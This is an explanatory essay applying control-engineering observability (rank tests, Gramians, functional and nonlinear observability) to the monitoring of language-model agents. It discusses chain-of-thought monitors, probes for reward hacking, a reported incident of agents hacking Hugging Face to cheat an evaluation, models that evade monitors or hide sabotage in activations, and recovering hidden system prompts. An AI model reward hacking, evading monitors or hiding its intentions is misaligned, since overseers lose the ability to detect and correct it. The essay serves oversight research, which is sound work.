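# Designing AI systems to be observable by their overseers: what control engineering offers and where it fails

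## What observability means in control engineering and in AI oversight

In control engineering, a system is observable if someone who knows its inputs and outputs over a finite time can work out its internal state. Engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants rely on observability because they can rarely put a sensor on everything they care about. Overseers of AI systems have a related problem. Developers deploy large language models as agents that write code, browse the web and run software for long stretches without a person watching each step, and overseers want to know what those agents are doing and why. AI researchers usually call the corresponding property monitorability. How far the engineers' methods apply to a trained model is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what the two terms mean.

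### Kalman's question

Suppose a car has no speedometer, only a sensor that reports its position along the road once a second. An observer needs two readings to work out the car's speed. If the readings are 100 metres and then 120 metres, and the driver holds a steady speed, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. If the driver is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the same readings imply a speed of 19 metres per second at the start of that second and 21 at the end. The observer therefore also needs to know what the driver did and how cars move.

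The car's state is its position and speed, because those two numbers, along with the driver's subsequent acceleration, determine where the car goes. The acceleration is the input. Position is the output, and each sensor reading is a measurement of it, usually with some error.

If the car has a speedometer instead of a position sensor, and nobody knows where it started, its position cannot be determined from the readings. Two cars a kilometre apart and travelling at the same speed will produce identical readings for as long as they drive, so neither more data nor better analysis can tell them apart.

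In 1960 the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman asked the general form of the question: what kind of information, and how much of it, does a controller need to achieve a desired type of control? Observability was part of the answer. The standard notation, the state-space form, is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here t counts time steps, and x(t), u(t) and y(t) list the state variables, inputs and outputs at step t. The matrix A describes how the state evolves without inputs, B how the inputs change it, and C which combinations of state variables the sensors measure. For the car, x holds position and speed. A adds the speed to the position every second, B converts acceleration into changes in both, and C selects position. Replacing the position sensor with the speedometer changes only C, but it makes the car unobservable. Engineers can check observability for any A and C with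 an algebraic rank test, and another matrix, the observability Gramian, measures how strongly each part of the state affects the outputs.

An unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can ascertain by measuring the available outputs (Gilbert, 1963). Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved a related limit on testing from outside. The relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable (meaning that the inputs can steer it), so no experiment using only its inputs and outputs can reveal anything about the rest.

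### What there is to observe in a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a new token, it turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which combine and transform them. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing body of work that treats this loop as a dynamical system, with a state, inputs and outputs.

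Reasoning models also write a chain of thought (CoT) for their own use before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* defines the CoT as the intermediate reasoning steps an agent generates while solving a task. The CoT both describes the reasoning and carries out some of it, because every token the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so later steps can build on an intermediate result.

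The engineering terms map onto an agent roughly as follows. An estimator is a procedure that infers the state from measurements.

| Term | Car | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Position and speed | The text so far, and the activations that the model computes from it |
| Input | Acceleration | Prompts, files, results from tools |
| Output | Position | CoT, answers, tool calls; activations too, if the overseer has access |
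| Estimator | Subtraction, corrected for acceleration | A monitor or a probe |

The mapping is loose. A language model is far from linear, so general functions have to take the place of A, B and C, and the simple tests no longer apply directly. There is also an oddity in the output row. A developer who holds the model's weights can copy out every activation, so in the engineer's sense the state is almost completely measured already. Yet the same developer may have no idea whether the agent is trying to cheat on a test. Access is only a small part of the difficulty for that developer. The quantity of interest is some unknown function of a very large set of numbers, and nobody has labelled the units. (An outside auditor who sees only the final answers has the access problem as well.)

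### Monitors, probes and monitorability

A monitor is a person, classifier or other model that judges an AI system's conduct from its actions, chain of thought (CoT) or activations. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that the monitor is now commonly a language model, which reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its CoT, or both, so that the developer can block an action before it does harm. The argument for including the CoT is that it may reveal the agent's intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, called CoT monitoring a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it lets some misbehaviour through and may be fragile.

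A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the scorer intended. Goodfire built probes that detect it in real time. The paper opens with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A record of the agents' actions would show the break-in, but a monitor has to infer why they did it.

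OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, have published differently worded definitions of monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adopts an earlier definition of it as the degree to which overseers can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Another OpenAI team's definition is closer to Kalman's language. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define monitorability by whether a monitor can predict a property of interest about an agent's behaviour from the agent's "latent state", which in their work mostly means the chain of thought.

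UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well overseers can use a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to work out what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Taylor and colleagues, in a paper the institute published the same day, define it more narrowly as the extent to which monitors can catch an agent doing something undesirable. If a monitor reliably flagged an agent's sabotage but could not describe what the agent was attempting, the agent would be highly monitorable under the narrower definition but less so under the primer's.

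None of these is observability in Kalman's sense, which is a yes-or-no property of a system and its sensors. Even a better engineer could not work out a car's position from its speedometer alone. Monitorability, by contrast, comes in degrees and depends on the monitor. A stronger monitor may extract more information from the same chain of thought, so a monitorability score describes the model and monitor together and can change when either does.

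### Logging, interpretability and faithfulness

Software engineers also use the word "observability" for the logs and metrics that help them debug a running service. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper on control theory and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), lists typical examples such as processor load, memory use, process counts and logs of system calls. Logging stores a system's outputs, but those outputs may not determine its state. Even a year of perfect speedometer readings does not show where a car started. Similarly, two agents might make the same edit to the same file, one to fix a bug and the other to leave a security hole for later, and a log of their actions would not show the difference.

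Interpretability research tries to understand how a network computes, which is more ambitious than knowing what state the network is in. Someone can infer a car's speed without knowing how its engine works, and a probe can flag reward hacking even if nobody has traced the computation that produces it. But inferring speed from position still requires a model of how cars move, and no such equations exist for a language model's plans and intentions. Interpretability is one possible source of them, which is why Perrier treats it as a way to get better system models and not as an alternative to control theory.

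The hardest of these distinctions is with CoT faithfulness, the extent to which the text reports the true causes of an answer. Guan and colleagues split monitorability into two requirements: the relevant information has to be in the latent state, and the monitor has to understand it. An unfaithful CoT can fail the first requirement, and even a faithful one fails the second if the monitor cannot understand it. They also argue that perfect monitorability does not require complete faithfulness. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2×2=4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the computation. They consider faithfulness too strict a condition for useful monitoring and hard or impossible to measure in practice, so OpenAI cares about it only where it affects monitorability.

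That seems right for arithmetic, but it is less reassuring when the unwritten part is a motive, because the monitor then has no shared knowledge to fill the gap.

### The case for control theory in alignment

Perrier starts from two complaints about alignment research. The first is that much of it consists of empirical findings about particular models, without the formal statements that would let others generalise or compare them. Perrier's remedy is control theory. The second is that the research lacks a shared account of where in an AI system each safeguard acts and how safeguards interfere with one another. For this, Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware to society, and lists measurements and controls for each. Perrier argues that formal estimation becomes critical in the layers covering training, behaviour and internal representations, whose states are high-dimensional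 and only partly observable.

A toy model shows what this would look like:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

The state w is the model's weights, u is the update that training applies, and ξ is the noise from training on small batches of data. The output y is a single safety or performance score, equal to a linear combination of the weights with coefficients c, plus noise v. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems with random noise, infers the weights from the scores, and a controller uses the estimate to choose the next update.

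In this example, the state is unobservable in Kalman's sense if there is more than one weight. The equations don't mix one weight into another, so every score measures the same weighted sum, and even a thousand scores would reveal nothing else about the weights. If training noise moves the weights in directions that don't change this sum, the filter's uncertainty about those directions grows without limit, and the steady-state filter that Perrier's solution requires does not exist. The overseer could keep the score on target while the rest of the model drifted. The example is only an illustration, and a richer set of scores would help, but it shows that borrowing the controller without first checking observability can give false assurance.

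Perrier considers several objections, one of which is that models with billions of parameters and highly nonlinear dynamics are beyond classical methods. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control are designed to handle uncertainty, and that approximate models can still yield useful bounds. This is a reason to try these methods, but it does not show that they work on a language model. Another objection is based on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Perrier answers that the law is a problem for every method based on optimisation, and that control theory at least has tools for worst-case opponents. But those tools need a description of what the opponent can do, and nobody yet has one for a trained model.

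A different argument, based on feedback, applies to models that keep learning after release or help build their successors. A spacecraft reaches Mars by measuring its errors and correcting them on the way, so it can tolerate a rough start and an imperfect model of the dynamics. Much alignment theory has instead assumed that developers must load exactly the right values at the start and hope they survive, which is like choosing the launch angle perfectly and then switching off the engines. Turbulence alone would throw such a rocket off course. A controller can also be much simpler than what it controls, as a thermostat is, which matters if weaker systems are to oversee stronger ones.

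To use feedback, overseers would need a definition of the target, ways of pushing the model back towards it, and sensors that detect misalignment before it compounds. The sensors must be accurate, because feedback based on a wrong reading steers the model just as firmly in the wrong direction. On this argument, there is reason for optimism about such sensors in principle, because people control the hardware and can read the weights and activations, but building them will probably require large advances in interpretability. By the same argument, it is preferable to start with a model aligned well enough not to work against its controller, a problem engineers don't face with a rocket and its star tracker.

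### Designing for observability

An engineer who finds that a car's position is unobservable can add a sensor, which changes C, or rebuild the car so that its position affects something the existing sensors measure, which changes A. AI developers can make similar changes by choosing which signals to collect and by choosing the model's architecture and training. The design question is whether these choices can produce a model whose monitors can determine specified facts about what it is doing and why.

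The main doubt is that a trained model, unlike a car, can change in response to being measured. If a monitor's verdicts influence training, directly or through the developer's choice of which model to keep, training may favour models that avoid being flagged over models that behave well. A model that knows about the monitor might also change its CoT without further training. Kalman's A and C stay fixed while the engineer takes measurements, but their counterparts in a trained model may not. OpenAI's November 2026 study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale them up, and the AISI team reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than it had expected. It is not yet settled how much of this trend comes from measurement.

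## How engineers test and measure observability

The rank test for a linear system needs only the matrices A and C, so engineers can run it before building the machine. They can also calculate how much error noisy sensors will leave in the estimate of the system's state. They need both because a system can pass the yes-or-no rank test while part of its state stays practically unknown.

For example, two vats in a chemical plant are cooling, and x₁ and x₂ are their temperatures in degrees above room temperature. Each minute the slow vat keeps 90 percent of x₁ and the fast vat keeps half of x₂, so A = diag(0.9, 0.5), a matrix with those two numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The plant has one thermometer, read every minute, and an operator wants to know both starting temperatures.

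### The rank test

If nothing heats the vats, the state after k steps is Aᵏx(0), and the readings are

y(0) = Cx(0)

y(1) = CAx(0)

y(2) = CA²x(0)

and so on. A heater would add terms to these equations, but an operator who knows its settings can calculate the extra terms and subtract them. Stacking C, CA, CA² and the rest gives the observability matrix O, and the whole list of readings equals Ox(0). The derivation of the rank test in Stanford University's *Observability and state estimation* (2009), a set of lecture notes, starts from this equation.

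No two starting states give the same readings exactly when O has full rank, meaning that its rank equals n, the number of state variables. The rank of O is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If two starting states p and q give the same readings, then Op = Oq, so O(p − q) = 0. If the rank is n, O turns only the zero vector into zero, so p and q must be the same state. If the rank is lower, O also turns some nonzero vector v into zero, and adding v to any starting state leaves every reading unchanged.

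The stack can stop at CAⁿ⁻¹ because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every higher power of A is a weighted sum of the lower ones. Later readings therefore add no new equations, so if n perfect readings don't determine the state, more readings won't either.

If the thermometer is in the slow vat, then C = [1, 0] and CA = [0.9, 0]. CA is a multiple of C, so the rank is 1. The fast vat is unobservable, because the readings would be the same whether it started 5 or 50 degrees above room temperature.

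Now let some heat from the fast vat reach the thermometer, which reads x₁ + 0.1x₂. This makes C = [1, 0.1] and CA = [0.9, 0.05]. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. Two readings are enough:

x₁(0) = 2.5y(1) − 1.25y(0)

x₂(0) = 22.5y(0) − 25y(1)

If the readings are 21 and 18.5, for instance, the slow vat started at 20 degrees and the fast vat at 10.

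Each reading mixes the two temperatures, and the operator can separate them only because they fall at different rates. If both vats kept 90 percent of their excess, CA would be [0.9, 0.09], a multiple of C again, and the system would be unobservable no matter how much heat leaked across. The toy model of training in Perrier's paper is unobservable for the same reason.

### The Gramian and noise

Real thermometers are slightly wrong. Suppose each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, which is roughly the typical size of the error. The formula for x₂(0) multiplies the errors in the two readings by 22.5 and 25, so the result is typically wrong by about 34σ. If σ is half a degree, that is about 17 degrees.

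More readings help, and engineers calculate how much from the observability Gramian,

W = Σ (Aᵀ)ᵏCᵀCAᵏ

where the sum runs over the readings k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. *Sensor Importance towards Observability Degree via Shapley Values* (2025) derives the Gramian from the energy of the output, meaning the sum of the squared readings. Since y(k) = CAᵏx(0), that sum is exactly x(0)ᵀWx(0). Over the same set of readings W also equals OᵀO, so the system is observable when W has no zero eigenvalue.

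By the same formula, if two starting states differ by a vector d, the squared differences between their readings add up to dᵀWd. When d points along an eigenvector of W, this sum is the eigenvalue times the squared length of d. If the eigenvalue is small, starting states that are far apart in that direction produce almost the same readings, and a little noise is enough to hide the difference.

For C = [1, 0], the eigenvalues are 5.26 and 0. For C = [1, 0.1], with W summed over infinitely many readings, the rows of W are about [5.263, 0.182] and [0.182, 0.013], and the eigenvalues are about 5.27 and 0.007. The weak direction lies within two degrees of arc of a pure change in the fast vat's temperature. If two starting states are ten degrees apart in that direction, the squared differences between their readings add up to 0.7 over all future readings. If σ is one degree, that total is less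 than the expected squared error of a single reading.

The standard way to estimate the starting state is least squares, which picks the state whose predicted readings best fit the actual ones. The Stanford University notes show that the covariance matrix of its error is the noise variance times the inverse of the Gramian, σ²W⁻¹. The typical error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is therefore σ/√λ. That is about 0.44σ in the strong direction and 12σ in the weak one, or roughly 0.2 and 6 degrees with the half-degree thermometer. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) shows the same effect in simulation, where the errors from thousands of runs formed an ellipsoid that was long in some directions and short in others.

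Taking more readings doesn't help much. Ten readings leave an error of about 13σ in the weak direction, and infinitely many still leave 12σ. In *Observability and state estimation*, a later version of the Stanford lecture, Lall explains that the effect of the starting state fades in a stable system, so late readings carry almost no information about it. Lall also gives a bound for errors that are not random. If the errors in ten readings had a root-mean-square size of σ but combined in the worst possible way, the estimate could be off by about 40σ.

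Passing the rank test can mean very little in practice, because the test treats a leak of 0.1 and a leak of 0.0000001 alike. *Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization* (2009) reports that some simple linear systems are observable in the traditional sense but practically unobservable, while some that fail the traditional test are practically observable, with only a small ambiguity left. For example, an operator who already knows that the fast vat started within a hundredth of a degree of room temperature loses almost nothing by being unable to see it.

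Many engineers therefore work with degrees of observability. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability*, a review article, distinguishes this approach from yes-or-no tests and notes that even in an observable system, measuring some variables can be more useful than measuring others. A common score is the Gramian's condition number, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. *Adaptive Visual Servoing for On-Orbit Servicing* (2024), on servicing spacecraft in orbit, uses this score to compare estimators and finds better observability when the estimator works with a minimal set of inertia parameters.

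These scores depend on the choice of units, but the rank does not. The condition number for the vats is about 750. It falls below 10 if the operator records the fast vat's temperature in units of ten degrees and leaves the slow vat's units unchanged. The vats and the thermometer are the same as before, and the error is still 12σ in degrees. Whether that error is too large depends on how large a difference in the fast vat's temperature matters to the plant, which cannot be determined from W.

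### Hidden parts of the state

When a system fails the rank test, engineers want to know what is hidden. In 1963 Kalman proved that a suitable change of coordinates splits the state of any linear system into four parts, now known as the Kalman decomposition:

| | Inputs can steer it | Inputs cannot steer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Outputs reveal it** | Controllable and observable | Observable only |
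| **Outputs do not reveal it** | Controllable only | Neither |

If each vat has an adjustable heater but the thermometer reads only the slow vat, the slow vat is controllable and observable, and the fast vat is only controllable. Without its heater, the fast vat is neither. The unobservable parts of a system affect neither its outputs nor its observable parts, so later readings won't reveal them either.

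In the vats, the hidden part is one of the named variables, but it can also be a combination of variables. One of Kalman's examples has four state variables and a sensor that responds to all of them, yet two of the four dimensions are unobservable. In another, an electrical network, an applied voltage changes the magnetic flux in an inductor and the charge on a capacitor, but their effects on the current cancel exactly. If the network starts at rest, it draws the same current as a plain resistor, so measurements at its terminals can't distinguish the two. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed numerous inaccurate stability analyses on engineers' failure to account for every mode of a system's response.

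Like the rank test, the decomposition shows whether a state is observable but not how well it can be estimated. With C = [1, 0.1], it puts both vats in the observable part regardless of the 12σ.

An unobservable part of a system matters less if it dies away by itself, and a system in which every unobservable part does so is called detectable. With C = [1, 0] the fast vat is unobservable, but its excess over room temperature halves every minute. After ten minutes, an operator who assumes that the vat is at room temperature will be wrong by less than a thousandth of the original excess.

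Suppose instead that a chemical reaction in that vat increases the difference between its temperature and the room's by 10 percent a minute. A vat that starts one degree above the room is 117 degrees above it after 50 minutes. The thermometer in the other vat registers none of this rise, so the system is not detectable. The car with only a speedometer is not detectable either, because an error in its assumed starting position never shrinks.

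Detectability lets the operator eventually learn the present state, but not the starting temperature. It also requires that nothing disturbs the hidden part. If random disturbances keep heating the fast vat, the uncertainty about its temperature settles above zero.

### Recovering one function of the state

Engineers often don't need to know the whole state. A system is functionally observable if its inputs and outputs over a finite time determine a chosen function of the state, z = Fx, where the matrix F picks out the quantities they need. The idea is as old as observability itself, which Kalman defined in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) for one linear function of the state at a time. He called a system completely observable if every such function was observable.

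The test compares F with the observability matrix O. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (Montanari, Duan and Motter, 2024) proves that Fx can be recovered if and only if each row of F is a weighted sum of the rows of O. Equivalently, adding the rows of F to O must not raise its rank.

If F = GO for some matrix G, then Fx(0) = GOx(0), so the observer can compute the wanted quantity, Fx(0), by applying G to the readings. If some row of F lies outside the row space of O, there is a vector v with Ov = 0 but Fv ≠ 0. Adding v to the starting state changes Fx(0) but none of the readings, so the readings can't determine it.

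For the vats with C = [1, 0], the row space contains only multiples of [1, 0]. The operator can therefore recover the slow vat's temperature, F = [1, 0], even though the system as a whole is unobservable. The operator cannot recover any function that depends even partly on the hidden part of the state, such as the fast vat's temperature, F = [0, 1], or the average of the two temperatures, F = [0.5, 0.5].

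With C = [1, 0.1], every F passes, but passing is again a poor guide to accuracy. The typical error in a single function of the starting state is σ√(FW⁻¹Fᵀ), which is 0.6σ for the slow vat, 12σ for the fast vat and nearly 6σ for the average. An engineer who needs only the slow vat's temperature can accept this thermometer, but one who needs the fast vat's probably wants a second sensor.

A popular shortcut avoids building O by checking one mode of the system at a time (a mode is a pattern of motion with its own rate of growth or decay). For full observability it gives the same result as the rank test, but its extension to a chosen function can be wrong. One counterexample in Montanari and colleagues amounts to a car with constant acceleration and only an accelerometer. The readings cannot determine the car's speed, because cars with the same acceleration can start at any speed, yet the extended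 shortcut classifies the speed as observable. The paper shows that the extended shortcut is valid when a change of coordinates makes A diagonal, as it already is for the vats, and for a somewhat wider class of systems.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the inputs. If someone adjusts a heater under the slow vat without telling the operator, any list of readings is compatible with any temperature in the fast vat, even though O has full rank. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) extends the theory to systems with unknown inputs. Other research tries to keep estimators small. An estimator of one function may have to track other quantities too, and *Complete Characterization of Minimum-Order Functional Observers from Darouach to Luenberger* (2026) works out the minimum number.

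### Nonlinear systems

Most real systems are nonlinear, and for them much of this convenience disappears. *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (Hermann and Krener, 1977) introduced the closest equivalent of the rank test. It applies to systems of the form ẋ = f(x, u), y = g(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and f and g are smooth, meaning they can be differentiated any number of times.

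The nonlinear test uses the outputs and their successive rates of change as the system moves under constant inputs (Lie derivatives). Each is a function of the state, and its gradient shows how sensitive it is to each state variable. These gradients replace the rows of O (those of C, CA, CA² and so on). If n of them are linearly independent at some state, an observer can distinguish that state from its neighbours without waiting for the system to travel far. For a linear system, the test reduces to the ordinary rank test.

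The test guarantees only that a state can be distinguished from its neighbours. Hermann and Krener give the example of a system with state x whose sensors report cos x and sin x. The system passes the test at every state, but adding a full turn to x changes neither output. A sensor on a wheel has this problem if it reports the angle but not the number of turns. In a linear system, by contrast, a state that can be distinguished from its neighbours can be distinguished from every other state.

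The verdict can also change with the operating point. Consider a constant quantity x and a sensor that reports x³. The gradient is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the test fails there. Yet every reading still corresponds to exactly one value of x. In the nonlinear case full rank is sufficient but not necessary, as *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) points out. (A noisy sensor of this kind would be poor near zero all the same, because it barely responds to small changes.)

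Observability can also depend on the inputs. In a linear system, their effects add to the output, so the choice of known input doesn't change what can be learned about the state. In a nonlinear system, some inputs may reveal a difference between states that others leave hidden. Suppose an observer is estimating how strongly a car responds to its accelerator pedal, treated as a constant state variable. The car's motion contains no information about this variable until someone presses the pedal.

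Even running the test can be hard. A linear system needs at most n blocks of rows, but *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) notes that for a general nonlinear system there is no upper limit on the number of derivatives to check. *Geometric Aspects of Observability of Hypergraphs* (2024) states that no easy criteria exist. Functional observability also applies to nonlinear systems. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) defines a system as functionally observable if two different values of the chosen function never occur with the same output signal.

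In practice, many engineers use simulation. They nudge each state variable up and down from an operating point, simulate the system after each change, and build an empirical Gramian from the differences in the outputs. This takes 2n runs for n state variables. *Nonlinear Observability via Koopman Analysis* (2019) warns that the method can require a lot of computation and that engineers cannot always choose the starting state. The result describes the system near that operating point, under the inputs used in the runs.

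Observability has no single accepted definition for stochastic nonlinear systems, according to *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (2020). These systems include any language model whose software picks tokens at random.

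## Deciding which state of a language model must be observable

In the chemical plant, the state was two temperatures, and the engineer only had to work out whether they could be determined from a thermometer's readings. A language model's state could be defined in several ways. Some of these possible states are observable almost by definition, but nobody yet knows how to observe the one that matters most to overseers.

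### Text, activations and intentions

The simplest candidate is the token window, the text that the model reads when it produces its next token, up to some maximum length. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, writes one step of generation as

s(t+1) = Π(s(t) ∘ w(t+1))

Here s(t) is the text in the window, w(t+1) is the new token, ∘ appends it, and Π drops the oldest tokens if the text no longer fits. The weights turn s(t) into probabilities for the next token. Text that has left the window has no further effect, so s(t) meets the definition of a state.

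The activations are another candidate. For every token, each layer computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Pakniyat proves that the KV cache is an exact internal state, because a token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that token.

These candidates differ greatly in size. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has a window of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, so a full window fits into about two kilobytes. The KV cache for that window holds nearly 19 million numbers, but it adds no information, because anyone with the weights can recompute it from the tokens.

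The text can also be recovered from the activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts give different activations at the last token with probability one. Their proof treats the distance between two texts' activations as a function of the weights. That function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have no chance of hitting. A hand-built example rules out the first case, and training by gradient descent does not push the weights into the set in the second. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations. Given the activations of one GPT-2 layer at every position, their algorithm tried tokens one position at a time until the activations matched. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an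 error, in 28 seconds each on average.

For a model with known weights, text and activations are two descriptions of the same state. Other architectures, such as Mamba, compress everything read so far into an internal state of fixed size, and Nosrati and colleagues discuss observability mainly for these. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) calls a Mamba model highly observable if its internal state strongly affects the scores it gives to possible next tokens. This definition is closer to the Gramian than to the rank test.

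What overseers usually want to know is something else, such as whether an agent intends to deceive them.

| Candidate state | What the overseer has | Can the overseer determine it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token window | The whole transcript, with prompts and tool results | Yes, by reading it |
| Token window | Only the model's own text, while older text drops out | Yes, once that text fills the window |
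| Activations | The whole transcript and the weights | Yes, by running the model again |
| Activations | Only the model's own text, while a hidden prompt stays in place | Often not |
| Intention to deceive | The transcript, the weights and every activation | Nobody has shown how |

### When a model's text determines its state

The second row of the table rests on a theorem by Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. (The "feelings" are a half-joking name for internal histories that a model's text does not reveal.) They describe a language model by

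y(t) = φ(x(t))

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bπ(y(t))

The state x is a window of c tokens. Applying A shifts every token one place and discards the oldest, and b puts the new token in the free place at the end. φ is the whole neural network, which turns the window into a vector y, and π turns that vector into a token.

Liu and colleagues distinguish observability, which concerns the starting state, from reconstructibility, which concerns the current one. Their theorem is about reconstructibility. For any deterministic φ and π, after t steps the outputs determine the last t tokens in the window, and from step c onwards they determine the whole window.

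We can prove this by listing the tokens in the window. The newest is π(y(t−1)), which the model has just produced. The one before it is π(y(t−2)), and so on back to π(y(0)). After c steps, all c places hold tokens that the observer saw the model produce. If the window holds four tokens and the model writes "all tests now pass", with one token per word, those four words are the state.

The argument also works when the software picks tokens at random, as long as the observer sees which ones it picked. An agent's window receives files and tool results too, so its overseer has to log those as well. If the window starts out with unknown text, the observer has to wait until new tokens have replaced all of it. In a million-token window full of unknown text, one unknown token is still there after the model has written 999,999.

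Once the starting text leaves the context window, it may be impossible to recover, since two prompts can lead to the same continuation. Liu and colleagues get full observability only by adding the starting text to what the observer sees, which makes the result trivial. They also consider recovering any text with the same "meaning", defined as the set of texts that produce the same vector y. This goal is hardly weaker than recovering the exact text, because the later result by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that such a set will almost always contain a single text.

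The proof treats φ as a black box, which is its main limitation for oversight. It holds equally for a network doing its job and one that plans sabotage in its activations at every step. Even a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, satisfies the theorem if only tokens carry over from one step to the next.

### Continuous feedback and hidden prompts

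The theorem holds because everything the model carries forward has to pass through a visible token. Liu and colleagues then remove that restriction and let the model feed back a continuous vector, Ky(t), where K is a matrix. They prove that for some choices of K and φ, the observer cannot determine the starting state, the current state, or even the meaning of either.

The proof constructs such a system. Its state never leaves a bounded region that contains every possible starting text, and its visible output is the same everywhere in that region, so the state can keep changing while the observer sees one constant output. This shows only that such a system exists. A model that always produced the same output would be useless, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much a useful model with continuous feedback would hide.

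Hidden prompts are a more ordinary obstacle. Many developers put a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before the user's text and do not show it to the user. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues added a hidden position at the start of the context window that never drops out. In the simplest version, it held a single word from the model's vocabulary. They tried 100 hidden words on GPT-2 and on LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, using sentences from a standard sentiment dataset as the user's prompts. The models always picked the most probable next token. The team then looked for the largest group of hidden words that produced identical outputs of up to 100 tokens.

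That group contained up to 35 percent of the hidden words on GPT-2 and 20 percent on LLaMA-2-7B. Other kinds of hidden content also failed the test:

| Content of the hidden place | Largest indistinguishable group, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable group, LLaMA-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed word | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| A vector that each step's output overwrites, as a simple memory | 80% | 30% |

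In the memory experiment, the observer even had the starting vector. The only unknown was a setting with 20 possible values, which controlled how many of the most probable tokens went into the memory.

These results are likelier to come from choosing the most probable token, which discards the other probabilities, than from a lack of space in the output. A hidden word can shift all the probabilities a little without changing which token is most probable. Space should not have been the limit, since nine tokens are enough, in principle, to give every possible average of ten GPT-2 tokens its own text. Different hidden prompts nearly always produced different activations inside the model, so someone who could read those activations could have separated cases that looked identical to the user.

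The user's input also affects which states can be told apart, as it can in other nonlinear systems. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a user prompt that would make GPT-2's outputs differ as much as possible between hidden words. With 1,000 possible hidden words, the optimized prompt cut the largest indistinguishable group to about 1 percent, or ten words. It did better than every handwritten prompt they tried, including an instruction to print the first token. However, the optimized prompt was a continuous vector, which users can't type into a chat window. Whether a better prompt could separate all the hidden words is an open problem.

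These figures are poor estimates for the models that developers deploy now, because the models tested are old and small, and real system prompts are much longer than one token. The published version, *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025), gives the same figures.

Later research has mostly tackled a related problem, recovering the hidden prompt itself. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities of possible next tokens as well as the text. These probabilities determine the last layer's activations up to a linear transformation, and the team trained a second model to guess the prompt from a sequence of them. The method recovered 51 percent of hidden prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23 percent for the best earlier method of this kind. With 32 steps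 of output, it recovered about 33 percent of prompts from the newer Llama 3 Instruct and 45 percent from Llama 2 Chat. The team suspects that more robust safety training explains the difference.

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reports that no existing method reliably recovers the input from output text or token scores alone. Its own search algorithm, which needs both the weights and the scores, recovers natural text of up to 17 tokens. *PTP* (2026) attempts the easier task of finding any prompt that could have produced the output. None of this work counts indistinguishable prompts the way Liu and colleagues did, so it doesn't settle whether newer models are more observable. It does show that the choice of measurement matters a lot, because token probabilities reveal far more about a hidden prompt than the chosen tokens do.

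### Why a complete record is not enough

Few of these obstacles apply to the developer, who can measure every aspect of the model, as Liu and colleagues point out in the 2025 version. The output matrix C is then the identity matrix, so the output is the state. The model passes the rank test with a single measurement, and every function Fx of the state is functionally observable.

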